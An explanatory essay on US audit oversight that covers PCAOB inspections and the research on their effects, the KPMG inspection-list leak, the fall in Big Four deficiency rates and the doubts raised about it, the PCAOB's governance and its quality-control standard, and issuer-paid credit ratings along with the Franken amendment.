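Inspectors question the audit team and read the working papers for the parts of the audit most likely to go wrong, but they do not repeat the audit. Suppose a retailer's auditor counted the stock in a few shops and took the figures for the rest from a computer report. The inspectors would look for evidence that the auditor had checked the report's accuracy, a step that auditors often neglected in those years. If they found none, they would describe the gap in a written comment form, and the firm could reply.

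The firm might reply that its team had checked the report but had not written this down. Auditors often complain that findings like this are about documentation, not bad auditing. The PCAOB answers that missing paperwork alone is not enough for a finding, and that inspectors consider other persuasive evidence that the auditor did the work, though the auditor's word alone doesn't count. A careful auditor with poor records can therefore receive the same finding as one who skipped the work, and outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

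If the reply does not satisfy the inspectors, they put the deficiency in Part I of their report, which the PCAOB publishes. Part I describes what the auditor failed to do but does not name the client. The firm must do the missing work to make sure its opinion on the accounts was justified, and it must correct its approach in later audits.

Part II of a PCAOB inspection report criticizes the firm's quality control, including how it pays partners, monitors audits and decides which clients to accept. The PCAOB publishes these criticisms only if the firm does not fix the problems within 12 months. This gives firms a strong reason to cooperate, but it can also keep serious criticisms secret. All the Big Four received quality control criticisms in their first inspections and dealt with them before the deadline, so the public never saw the details.

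The early inspections found errors in companies' accounts as well as poor audit documentation. Gipper and colleagues counted 84 restatements that PCAOB reports from 2003 to 2005 mentioned in connection with findings, though the inspections did not necessarily cause all of them. In the 2004 inspections, the PCAOB found that five Deloitte clients had misclassified some liabilities. Deloitte searched its other audits and found the same error at three more clients. The PCAOB also alerted other audit firms, which led to further restatements.

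### Auditors whom the inspectors could not reach

These examples show that inspections found errors, but measuring their overall effect requires a comparison group. Every US firm that audits public companies is subject to inspection, so researchers have studied foreign auditors instead. The PCAOB must also inspect foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States, and it began doing so in 2005, but some governments would not let its inspectors in. The Accountant reports that the PCAOB published a list of more than 400 foreign companies whose auditors it could not inspect. The European Commission, China and Switzerland had refused access.

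Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB could inspect with those whose auditors it could not. Where inspectors had access, auditors issued more going-concern opinions, more material weaknesses were reported, and there were fewer signs that managers had manipulated earnings. The two groups of auditors looked similar before inspections began, so lasting differences between countries are unlikely to explain the result. The benefit also appeared in countries with their own audit regulator.

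The test measures the effect of expecting an inspection as well as the effect of being inspected, since auditors who know that inspectors can come may work more carefully beforehand. Of the three measures, the extra material weaknesses are the best evidence, because somebody has to test a company's controls to find them. Aobdia's results cast doubt on the other two. The refusals applied to whole countries, so other changes in those countries in the same years could also have affected the results.

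Investors also seem to have cared whether the PCAOB could inspect foreign auditors. *Market Reaction to the PCAOB's Inability to Conduct Foreign Inspections* (2011) found that when the PCAOB first named the foreign auditors it had not inspected, in August 2009, the share prices of those auditors' clients fell significantly.

China resisted PCAOB inspections longer than any other country. Congress eventually pressured the companies instead of the auditors. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020, as later amended, requires a company to be delisted if the PCAOB cannot inspect its auditor for two years in a row. Several hundred Chinese companies, together worth about $1 trillion, were listed in the United States, according to Fried (2024). In December 2022 the PCAOB announced that it had obtained full access to audit firms in mainland China and Hong Kong.

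### What auditors did after critical reports

DeFond and Lennox studied American auditors' audits of internal controls, using what PCAOB inspectors wrote rather than whether an inspection took place. The share of Big Four clients in the study's data that received adverse opinions on their controls fell from 10.0% in 2005 to 1.9% in 2010. Companies might have fixed their controls, but an SEC official suggested in 2009 that auditors might also be failing to find or report weaknesses. From 2010 the PCAOB told its inspectors to focus on whether auditors had enough evidence for their opinions on controls.

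Some firms then received much harsher reports than others. DeFond and Lennox tested whether those firms went on to fail more of their clients' controls, using 13,933 opinions for fiscal years 2010 to 2013 and an equation of this form:

adverse opinion on controls (1 or 0) = a × (share of inspected audits with control-testing deficiencies) + b × (share with only other deficiencies) + client traits + year effect + audit-firm effect + residual

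The equation compares each firm with itself at other times and removes changes common to all firms. The estimated chance that a client would receive an adverse opinion was 5.2% after a report with a high rate of deficiencies in control audits (the 90th percentile) and 2.0% after a report with a low rate (the 10th percentile).

This is the best answer to the complaint about documentation. If the auditors whom inspectors faulted had done the work and only failed to record it, keeping better records would not have led them to find more weaknesses.

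The additional adverse opinions went disproportionately to companies whose accounts were wrong at the time, as later restatements showed. This suggests that auditors had not simply become harsher to please the inspectors. In addition, none of the inspection reports in the sample blamed an auditor for failing to give an adverse opinion. Inspectors criticized poor testing and poor judgment of how serious a weakness was, which a firm could not fix by giving more adverse opinions at random.

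Even so, auditors continued to miss most of the bad cases. Among Big Four clients whose accounts later needed restating, the share that had received an adverse opinion on their controls rose from 3.8% in 2010 to 9.0% in 2013, still less than half the 2005 rate.

Aobdia used the PCAOB's confidential records again in a second study. *The Impact of the PCAOB Individual Engagement Inspection Process* (2018) found that auditors put in more effort after inspectors found a deficiency, including on audits that the inspectors had not reviewed. As the Deloitte case shows, a firm that learns of a mistake in one audit can look for the same mistake in others. This matters because inspectors see only a small fraction of audits, so most investors would gain nothing if firms fixed only the files that inspectors had criticized.

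*The effect of PCAOB inspections on Big 4 audit quality* (Carcello, Hollingsworth and Mastrolia, 2011), an earlier study, found that abnormal accruals at Big Four clients fell after the first inspection and again after the second. This fits the other results but adds little, since accruals are a weak measure of audit quality and other parts of Sarbanes-Oxley were taking effect in the same years.

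### Whether investors trusted the accounts more

Better audits are worth more if investors believe in them. Gipper and colleagues measured that belief by how strongly share prices respond to earnings news. (Gipper and Leuz also worked on the study of partner rotation.) Suppose analysts expect a company to earn $2.00 per share and it reports $2.10. If investors trust the figure, the share price should rise. If they suspect that managers stretched it and the auditor let them, it should rise less. Researchers call the strength of this reaction the earnings response coefficient:

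change in share price = earnings response coefficient × (reported earnings per share − analysts' forecast)

The study measured price changes over the three days around each earnings announcement, minus the market's movement. This measure is useful because the response to earnings news should grow only once inspections have given auditors a reason to change their work. Share prices themselves could have risen as soon as Congress passed the law, because investors look ahead.

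The researchers used two comparison groups. For the large audit firms, which the PCAOB began inspecting in 2003 and 2004, they compared 4,289 US clients with 579 foreign companies listed on US exchanges. The foreign companies traded in the same market and faced most of the same Sarbanes-Oxley rules. Their auditors mostly belonged to the same global networks, but the PCAOB was not yet inspecting those auditors.

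The PCAOB spread its first inspections of small US audit firms over three years. Researchers could therefore compare clients of firms already inspected with clients of firms still waiting. The sample is much smaller, roughly 900 to 1,200 company-years, but the comparison doesn't rely on foreign companies, and the first inspections mostly came at different times from the other Sarbanes-Oxley rules.

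In a 2016 revision of the paper, the coefficient rose by 0.79 more for US clients of large firms than for the foreign companies. In the example above, the share price would rise by about 8 cents more on the 10-cent surprise. The coefficient had moved similarly in the two groups before the inspections. The increase was weak after the limited trial inspections of 2003 and stronger, between 1.15 and 1.60, after the full inspections of 2004. Among clients of small audit firms, the coefficient rose by 0.79 after the inspectors' visit, or by 1.06 after their report was published.

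To give a sense of scale, Gipper and colleagues translated these numbers into a company's cost of capital, the return that investors demand for holding its shares. If investors demand 10% a year, a permanent extra dollar of annual profit is worth $1 now plus $1 / 0.10 for the future, or $11. An increase of 0.788 in the response would be equivalent to a fall in the required return from 10% to about 9.3%:

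1 + 1 / r = 11 + 0.788, so r ≈ 0.0927

For the small firms' clients, the equivalent fall in the cost of capital is from 10% to about 9.0%. These would be large savings, but nobody observed companies raising money more cheaply. The calculation assumes that every earnings surprise is permanent, and real share prices respond much less to earnings than the theoretical figure of 11 implies.

The study's results count against two rival explanations. If the scandals had made companies improve their reporting on their own, the effect should have been strongest among Andersen's former clients, and it wasn't. The new audits of internal controls don't explain the increase either, because it was at least as large for companies exempt from them. Trading around the publication of annual reports also increased after inspections began. The published version, *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2020),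 reached the same conclusion.

The study measures how much investors trust the accounts, and they could be wrong to trust them more. But the result probably reflects a real improvement, because there is also evidence that auditors tested controls more thoroughly. Of the three authors, one had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and another an adviser there, but they used public data that others can check.

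In *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility*, Shroff (2015) tried to separate the effects of better accounts from the effects of greater trust in them. He studied foreign companies that had no dealings with the SEC but used auditors that the PCAOB inspected because of other clients. He compared them with companies from the same countries whose auditors had no SEC-registered clients. After the inspections, the first group's accruals became more reliable, which suggests that the auditors improved their work for all their clients. But the companies in that group did not borrow or invest more.

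That changed when the PCAOB published its report on the auditor, on average 863 days after finishing the inspection. The companies' long-term debt then rose by about 11.5% and their investment by 10.9%, relative to the comparison group. Their accounts did not improve further at that point, so Shroff attributes the change to lenders' greater trust. The effect was larger for companies that had trouble raising money and for those with auditors outside the Big Four, as one would expect if lenders had lacked trust before.

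The increases are surprisingly large, given that the report is about the auditor and doesn't mention the company. Some of the increase could be a delayed response to the better accounts, although publication dates varied enough to make this less likely. Shroff also warns against applying the figures to the United States, because many of the companies were in countries with weaker regulation, where an American inspection could add more.

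### Whether the reports identify weak auditors

Whether inspection reports help people choose between auditors is a separate question from whether inspections improve audits in general. One version of *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, a study from Singapore Management University, found that the PCAOB's reports distinguished better auditors from worse ones, but found no evidence that the old peer-review opinions did. It measured quality using abnormal accruals, restatements, going-concern opinions and how often clients just met analysts' forecasts.

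Another version, by Zhang and Gunny, narrows this result considerably. Among firms inspected every three years, the clients of those whose reports described serious deficiencies had larger abnormal accruals and more restatements. For firms that the PCAOB inspects every year, the results conflicted, and the reports did not seem to separate good auditors from bad. This makes sense, because a large firm has hundreds or thousands of clients and nearly always has some deficient audits. But these firms audit most of the stock market, so the reports are least informative for the companies that hold most of investors' money.

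Clients do not seem to rely on the reports much either. DeFond and Lennox cite research that found no significant loss of market share among US auditors after unfavorable inspection reports, whereas auditors had lost clients after bad peer reviews. But Shroff cites a study in which small auditors lost clients after inspectors found errors in accounts the auditors had approved. Peer-review opinions were easier to use because they graded the whole firm, while the PCAOB gives no overall grade and keeps most criticism of quality control secret.

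Löhlein's *From peer review to PCAOB inspections* (2016) reviewed the research on both systems. In a summary for the LSE blog, he concluded that investors and audit committees do not seem to find the reports helpful for making decisions. This is compatible with the stronger response to earnings news, because investors may trust audits more when they know that inspectors are checking them, even if they don't use the reports.

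### Small audit firms that left, and other costs

More than 600 audit firms with fewer than 100 SEC-registered clients stopped auditing such companies after Sarbanes-Oxley. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, argued that this raised the average quality of audits. The firms that left were more likely than those that stayed to have avoided peer review or broken PCAOB rules, and they had worse results when reviewed or inspected. Their former clients were more likely to receive a going-concern opinion from the next auditor.

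Fargher, Jiang and Yu, in *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation*, used abnormal accruals and restatements to compare the departing firms with the small firms that took over their clients. They found no sign that the departing firms had done worse audits, so on this evidence the departures did not clearly improve audit quality. Restatements are better evidence of quality than violations of PCAOB rules, because a firm about to leave the market has little reason to keep up with the rules. Its violations may reflect its plans to leave more than the quality of its audits.

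PCAOB inspections reduced companies' choice of auditor. Löhlein puts the loss of small audit firms at almost half and attributes it directly to the inspections, though the other new rules and the cost of complying with them must have contributed. A small company that lost its auditor had fewer firms to choose from, and its new one may have charged more.

Inspections also raised costs for companies whose auditors stayed. In DeFond and Lennox's study of control audits, fees rose after critical reports, but the increase was statistically significant only at the firms that the PCAOB inspects every year. DeFond and Lennox treat the higher fees as a sign that auditors were doing more work. That is probably right, but clients paid for that work, including any that auditors did only to show inspectors a fuller file.

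Audit costs also rose for private companies and nonprofits, because they hire from the same limited supply of auditors. After Sarbanes-Oxley, private companies made 12% less use of accounts checked by an outside accountant when seeking bank financing, and the yearly increase in nonprofits' audit fees more than doubled, according to Chicago Booth's *How Sarbanes-Oxley Led to Pricier Audits for Everyone*. These figures reflect the whole law, not just PCAOB inspections, and the new audits of internal controls probably account for much of the extra demand for auditors.

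No study has weighed these costs against the benefits of inspections. Gipper and colleagues say that their paper "neither provides evidence of net benefits nor a complete cost-benefit analysis". The evidence that inspections improved audits is stronger than the evidence for most of Sarbanes-Oxley, because comparisons with several different groups all suggest an improvement.

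## What inspection results can hide: leaks, falling deficiency rates and control of the inspector

In 2023 PCAOB inspectors found Part I.A deficiencies, meaning opinions signed without enough evidence, in 26% of the Big Four audits they reviewed. In 2025 they found them in 8%. Audits may have improved that much, but the published rate also depends on which audits the inspectors choose, how hard they look and what happens to their findings before publication:

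published deficiency rate = share of inspected audits with a serious deficiency × P(inspectors find it) × P(the finding stays in the report)

If 30% of inspected audits were deficient, inspectors found 80% of those, and every finding reached the report, the published deficiency rate would be 24%. That rate would fall to 8% if auditors improved until only 10% of their audits were deficient, but it could also fall to 8% if inspectors picked safer audits or the board deleted two-thirds of the findings. A firm that knew which audits inspectors would open could also lower the rate by fixing only those.

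### The KPMG leak

KPMG staff tried to find out in advance which audits the PCAOB would inspect. The firm had done poorly in inspections for several years, and it recruited people from the PCAOB who knew the inspectors' plans. One of them, Brian Sweet, testified that a KPMG partner asked him for the list of audits, according to POGO's *How Accountants Took Washington's Revolving Door to a Criminal Extreme*. Prosecutors said another recruit, Cynthia Holder, who joined KPMG in 2015, had passed on confidential information while still at the PCAOB and later got more from a former colleague there (Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024)).

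The scheme took place between 2015 and 2017, according to trial evidence reported by the International Accounting Bulletin. Senior KPMG staff used the lists to doctor audit work before inspectors saw it. KPMG uncovered the scheme in 2017 and agreed in June 2019 to pay the SEC $50 million. The settlement also covered cheating by auditors on training exams.

Six people were convicted of federal crimes. Four pleaded guilty, and in March 2019 a jury convicted David Middendorf, KPMG's head of audit quality, and Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspections leader. Middendorf received a year and a day in prison and Wada nine months, according to Latham & Watkins' *2nd Circ Drops Fraud Charges Against Ex KPMG Exec*.

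Courts threw out all the convictions. Wire fraud requires taking property, and in 2022 a federal appeals court in New York ruled in another case that advance knowledge of a regulator's plans is not property. Prosecutors conceded that the inspection lists didn't qualify either, and on December 5, 2023, the court sent Middendorf's and Wada's cases back for dismissal (King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*). Judges also vacated the four guilty pleas, the last of them Holder's, in March 2024, after she had served eight months.

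These rulings were about what counts as property, not whether the leak happened. All six were barred from practicing before the SEC, and most lost their accounting licenses, according to Bloomberg Government's *KPMG Inspection Cheating Case Wraps But Painful Lessons Linger* (2024). The PCAOB tightened its data security and set up an ethics tip line, and KPMG moved its internal inspectors out of the audit practice. Anyone who leaked an inspection list in New York today would probably face more risk from regulators than from a wire fraud charge.

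### The fall in deficiency rates

The table shows the number of audits with Part I.A deficiencies at the six largest firms, by inspection year. The Big Four figures come from the PCAOB's *Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), *2025 Inspection KPMG LLP* (2026) and *2025 Inspection PricewaterhouseCoopers LLP* (2026). Figures for the other two firms come from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026).

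| Firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| **Big Four together** | 59 of 230 (26%) | 50 of 255 (20%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
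| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

The Big Four's combined rate was also 26% in 2022, according to George Kramer, who worked as a PCAOB lawyer for 12 years. He gives the figure in his September 2026 post on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*

EY had the largest drop among the Big Four. To see whether luck could explain it, suppose the true chance of a finding was the same in both years. The best estimate of that chance combines the two samples:

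pooled rate = (18 + 3) / (64 + 64) ≈ 0.164

standard error = √(0.164 × 0.836 × (1/64 + 1/64)) ≈ 0.0655

z = (0.281 − 0.047) / 0.0655 ≈ 3.58

A fall at least this large would happen by chance about 1 time in 5,800, close to Kramer's figure of 1 in 6,000. That formula is an approximation and is less reliable when one of the counts is as small as three. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes directly, gives about 1 in 3,600. Kramer also singled out EY because its fall was the most dramatic of four, and the chance that at least one of four firms would show such a fall is up to four times as high, or about 1 in 900. Luck is still a poor explanation, and Kramer puts the odds of a chance result for the Big Four together at 1 in 14,000.

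The test uses only the number of findings, so it can't distinguish between the remaining explanations. A drop from 18 findings to 3 would give the same z whether EY's auditors had improved or somebody had deleted 15 findings.

### Did inspectors choose easier audits?

The inspection reports contain some evidence on how audits were selected. In both 2024 and 2025, inspectors chose 48 EY audits for their risk, 12 at random and 4 for a team that studies special topics. The mix at the other three firms was the same or nearly the same. Inspectors could still have picked safer audits for the "risk-based" group, but not for the random one.

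Inspectors choose some Big Four audits for reasons other than risk, mostly at random. Of these, 12 of 59 were deficient in 2023, 5 of 63 in 2024 and 1 of 64 in 2025. The drop from 2024 to 2025 is small enough to be chance, but the fall over the two years would be unexpected if deficiency rates had fallen mainly because inspectors picked easier audits.

Inspectors also kept examining difficult parts of the accounts. They reviewed revenue, the area they examine most, in 179 Big Four audits in 2024 and 185 in 2025. The share of those audits with revenue deficiencies fell from 11% to 4%. The PCAOB warns that its results are not necessarily comparable between years because the mix of audits and topics changes, but the visible changes in that mix are too small to explain much of the drop.

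### Better audits or a softer inspector

EY attributes its improved results to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff, which included using more AI and redesigning the work so that teams concentrate on difficult judgments (Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*). Deloitte also points to technology. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) calls the results "meaningful progress" in fixing problems found in earlier inspections, but cautions against treating them as a full measure of a firm's work. It reports that deficiencies at the six largest firms fell by 13%. That figure understates the improvement, because the rate fell by about 13 percentage points and the number of deficient audits fell by more than half, from 81 to 39.

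Part of EY's improvement is a recovery from an unusually bad period. Its deficiency rate rose from 21% in 2021 to 46% in 2022, according to EY (2025). Low rates are also not new, since inspectors found deficiencies in only 2 of 53 Deloitte audits in 2020.

Kramer finds the official story hard to believe. He calculates that the Big Four's deficiency rate would have been between 14% and 17% in 2025 if the earlier trend had continued. The PCAOB published a staff study to explain the smaller improvement in 2024 but nothing similar for 2025.

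Kramer also finds the reports' dates odd. The PCAOB dated all four of the previous year's reports February 26, 2025. This time it dated Deloitte's and KPMG's May 21, 2026, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22, and released them together on August 13. Firms see a draft and have 30 days to contest it with the board, which can remove findings. They can then ask the SEC to review the final report under its Rule 140. Kramer suspects that firms did one or the other. He thinks they more likely went to the board, because the PCAOB normally publishes a version of the report without the disputed findings during an SEC review, and he saw no such versions.

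The SEC sometimes acts on these requests. In 2026 the PCAOB updated one earlier inspection report after an SEC decision under Rule 140, without announcing what had changed. Kramer adds that the PCAOB's chairman, the chairman's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work for EY, and that neither agency has said whether the three stayed out of decisions about the firm. He admits that his theory piles "one speculation on top of another", because the law keeps the process secret.

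The timing counts against part of his theory. On October 1, 2025, four months before the PCAOB's new chairman took office, EY forecast that its deficiency rate would be below 10%, according to Bloomberg Law's *EY Touts Audit Turnaround in Pending Inspection Results* (2025). With 64 audits inspected, that meant six or fewer deficient audits, compared with 18 the year before. The final count was three. Unless EY was already counting on winning challenges, late deletions can explain only a small part of the drop.

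The forecast doesn't rule out gentler inspections during 2025, when the PCAOB had already lost its chair and survived an attempt to abolish it. The PCAOB still faulted 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected that year, down from more than 75% (Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026)), and about a third of those at BDO and Grant Thornton. These figures show that it had not become lenient with every firm, but they can't disprove Kramer's concern that it became lenient with the largest and most influential ones.

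Big Four audits probably did improve, but nobody outside the process can measure by how much. Most of the audits inspected in 2025 covered fiscal years ending in 2024, so the auditors did much of the work before the PCAOB's troubles began. Some of the missing evidence is in the draft inspection reports, which audit firms may show to their clients' audit committees. Kramer urges the committees to ask what changed between draft and publication, and Congress could ask too.

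### Who controls the PCAOB

Congress tried to protect the PCAOB from political pressure by making it a nonprofit corporation, funding it mainly through fees on public companies, and giving its five members staggered five-year terms. The SEC appoints the members and approves the board's budget and rules, but under the original law it could remove a member only for good cause.

In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the rule that the SEC could remove PCAOB members only for cause. The Court assumed that the president could also remove SEC commissioners only for cause, and held that two layers of protection left the president with too little control over the board. The rest of the law survived, but the SEC can now remove board members at will.

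Under both parties, SEC chairs have changed the PCAOB's leadership. Jay Clayton's SEC replaced the entire board in December 2017, after the KPMG leak became public. Gary Gensler's SEC removed the chairman, William Duhnke, in June 2021 and then replaced most of the members. Erica Williams, who took over in 2022, resigned in July 2025 at the request of SEC chair Paul Atkins. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* points out that a change of board with each administration is not new. The people who decide what goes into inspection reports therefore know they may lose their jobs after the next election.

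In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate dropped the provision. The SEC then named Demetrios Logothetis, a retired EY auditor, as chairman and appointed three other new members. Logothetis and two of the other appointees took office in February 2026. George Botic, a former head of inspections who had been acting chair, stayed on.

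The PCAOB's 2026 budget is $362.1 million, 9.4% less than 2025's. It cut the chairman's pay by 52%, to about $323,000, and the other members' pay by 42% (Thomson Reuters' *SEC approves PCAOB's 2026 budget with major cuts to spending* (2026)). It also reduced the workforce. Atkins called the budget "an initial step in refocusing the PCAOB on its core mission" (*Statement On PCAOB 2026 Budget*).

A board member offered another reason in the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, arguing that since earlier boards had cited rising deficiency rates to justify a bigger budget, falling rates should justify a smaller one. That reasoning is consistent, but a smaller staff may find fewer deficiencies, and the lower rate could then be used to justify another cut.

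In August 2026 the PCAOB planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). But in November it created five specialized enforcement units, including one for the global audit networks (Bramwell, 2026, *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*). The new units may not bring more cases, but the one for global networks suggests that the PCAOB has not abandoned enforcement against the large firms.

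### Inspecting firms instead of single audits

Logothetis wants inspectors to focus on each firm's system of quality control, including its leadership, culture and monitoring, rather than on deficiencies in individual audits. Inspectors review only 64 audits a year at each of the Big Four, while a flaw in how a firm trains or supervises people can affect all its clients. The Center for Audit Quality supports a stronger focus on these systems.

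The drawback is that criticisms of quality control stay private if the firm fixes the problems in time. If inspectors review fewer individual audits, more of their findings will fall under that rule, and outsiders will lose much of the evidence that Kramer based his questions on.

The change depends partly on QC 1000, a standard that requires firms to identify risks to the quality of their audits, respond to them and evaluate the results every year. It replaces standards the accounting profession wrote decades ago. The PCAOB adopted it in May 2024 and the SEC approved it that September. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce thought the old standards needed an overhaul but that the board had needed more time to get it right (Peirce (2024), in *SEC as EQCF*). The board later postponed QC 1000 by a year because some firms were struggling to comply, then amended it on September 9, 2026. The SEC approved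 the amendments on November 2, and the standard takes effect on December 15, 2026.

Logothetis said firms had found some provisions unclear and more expensive than expected, without enough benefit to audits. He described the changes as "not a retreat" (PCAOB's *Supplemental Request for Comment*). The main ones, as the PCAOB listed them in September, are these:

- Firms that do no work under PCAOB standards no longer have to design a quality control system.
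- After finding a deficiency in one audit, a firm must look for similar ones elsewhere only if the deficiency left, or could have left, an opinion wrong or without enough evidence.
- Firms can choose the date of their annual evaluation, and they must keep records for five years instead of seven.
- Firms that audit more than 100 issuers no longer need an outside reviewer for their quality control evaluation.

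The first three look fairly harmless. For instance, serious deficiencies still trigger a wider search. The main dispute was over the outside reviewer. The original standard required at least one independent person to examine the judgments a firm made in grading its own system, and some firms said they could not find qualified people.

Ho's *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism* reports another reason Logothetis gave for dropping the requirement. The firm would choose, pay and evaluate the reviewer and could remove them, so the reviewer might prefer to keep the firm happy. Auditors have the same conflict with their own clients. This is a good argument for having someone else appoint the reviewer, though Logothetis said that would be difficult to arrange at private firms.

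Members of the PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group wanted to keep some form of independent challenge. Jeffrey Mahoney, writing for them, argued that the board had overstated the cost by using the pay of S&P 500 directors as a benchmark for a much narrower job. He also thought the board had overlooked the private equity money flowing into audit firms, which he saw as a growing reason for outside scrutiny.

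Botic voted for the amendments but regretted losing the reviewer completely. The board had considered keeping the requirement for the five firms that audit more than 500 issuers, and he doubted that cost was a serious obstacle for them. He thought the economic analysis did not clearly justify either adding the reviewer in 2024 or removing it in 2026.

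## Who pays and who chooses the rating agency: the remedy Congress proposed and the SEC did not adopt

Issuers choose and pay their rating agencies, just as audit firms would have chosen and paid the outside reviewers that the PCAOB dropped in 2026. In Dodd-Frank, Congress came close to ending this arrangement for ratings of structured securities like those whose ratings collapsed in 2007–2008, but it left it to the SEC to adopt the change, and the SEC never did.

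### How issuers came to pay, and how they shop

For about sixty years the agencies sold their ratings to investors, mostly in printed manuals. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in 1974. Nobody has a definitive explanation for the switch, but *How do the rating agencies earn their living?* gives two likely reasons: photocopiers let investors share a manual instead of buying it, and issuers were willing to pay because they needed ratings to sell bonds to regulated institutions.

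Issuers also choose the agency, which is the bigger problem. A bank assembling a mortgage security can show the loans to several agencies, learn roughly what rating each would give, and hire the most generous. This practice, called rating shopping, can inflate ratings even if every agency is honest.

Suppose a security deserves an A. Three agencies assess it independently, and each is equally likely to rate it one notch too high, correctly, or one notch too low. Each agency is right on average. But the issuer publishes only the best of the three ratings:

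P(published rating is too high) = 1 − (2/3)³ ≈ 0.70

P(published rating is correct) = (2/3)³ − (1/3)³ ≈ 0.26

P(published rating is too low) = (1/3)³ ≈ 0.04

average error = 0.70 − 0.04 ≈ 0.67 notches too high

If the agencies' errors were two notches instead of one, the average inflation would double. Issuers therefore gain most from shopping for ratings on complicated securities, on which honest agencies disagree most. Investors could subtract two-thirds of a notch from the rating if they knew the issuer had asked three agencies, but they usually can't see which others it asked. If someone other than the issuer picked one of the three agencies at random, the average error would fall to zero and the chance of an inflated rating to one in three, though the rating would still be wrong two times out of three.

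Ratings shopping also tempts agencies to be dishonest, since one that keeps losing business can win it back by relaxing its standards. In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the agencies to agree to charge upfront for their work. An agency then had less to lose by disappointing an issuer, but the issuer still chose which agency to hire next time.

### Does payment bias ratings?

Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. While S&P still charged investors, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Once it charged issuers too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. They rose only for bonds that were expected to bring higher fees or had weaker credit, where the agency had more to gain from a generous rating or the issuer had more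 reason to want one.

However, a higher rating isn't necessarily less accurate. Bonsall (2014), in *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties*, argues that contracting with the issuer gives an agency better access to private information. Using the same historical switches, Bonsall found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely at predicting default than those paid by investors. An agency working only from public documents might rate cautiously, then raise its ratings when it learns more.

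Both findings can be true. The link to expected fees looks like favoritism, but large or risky borrowers may also have more private information to share. The two papers show that issuer payment raised ratings in the 1970s, but not that it made them less accurate.

Later evidence is less favorable to having issuers pay. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by one agency that charged issuers and another that charged investors. The ratings differed more where the issuer-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Better information alone would not obviously explain that pattern.

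The evidence is strongest for the securities that failed in the crisis. Griffin and Tang studied collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), which repackage mortgage securities or other debts into new layers. They compared two teams at one agency, one that rated new deals and a surveillance team that monitored them. The surveillance team, which was less involved in winning business, judged the securities more accurately, and the size of the gap between the teams predicted later downgrades. Because both teams worked for the same agency, the difference is hard to attribute to a bad model or to shared optimism about house prices.

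In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading agency often allowed a larger AAA layer than its own main model supported. The CDOs with the largest adjustments were later downgraded the most. If the adjustments had reflected real insight into the deals, those CDOs should have done no worse than the others, though this doesn't prove that fees motivated the adjustments.

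### More competition may not help

If issuers shop for generous ratings, adding agencies could make ratings worse. Becker and Milbourn's *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (2011) studied Fitch's growth into a serious rival to Moody's and S&P. As Fitch gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings rose, matched bond yields less closely and predicted default less accurately.

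Raymond McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, wrote in a 2007 memo that "ratings quality has surprisingly few friends" because issuers want high ratings and investors don't want downgrades on bonds they own (*Looking at Credit-Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* (2014)).

But Fitch did not grow at random, and it may have gained most in industries where ratings were changing for other reasons. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, allowed for unobserved differences between industries and found no link between Fitch's market share and inflated ratings.

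The evidence on government ratings is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, found that S&P and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. Pressure from regulators weakened any tendency to inflate ratings to win business. Nobody has shown that competition reliably makes ratings more accurate.

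### The Franken amendment

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for a proposal by Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, to stop issuers of structured securities from choosing the agency that gave each security its initial rating. A new board, overseen by the SEC, would assign the agency instead. The board could use a lottery or a rotation, or send more work to agencies with better records. The issuer would still pay and could buy more ratings afterward, but investors would always see one from an agency the issuer had not picked.

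When the House and Senate merged their bills, they turned the proposal into section 939F of Dodd-Frank, which required the SEC to study the idea first. According to Chapman and Cutler's *Franken Amendment (Section 939F)*, the SEC must then implement the Senate's system unless it decides that an alternative would better serve the public interest and protect investors. Franken's supporters read this as a guarantee that the SEC would act.

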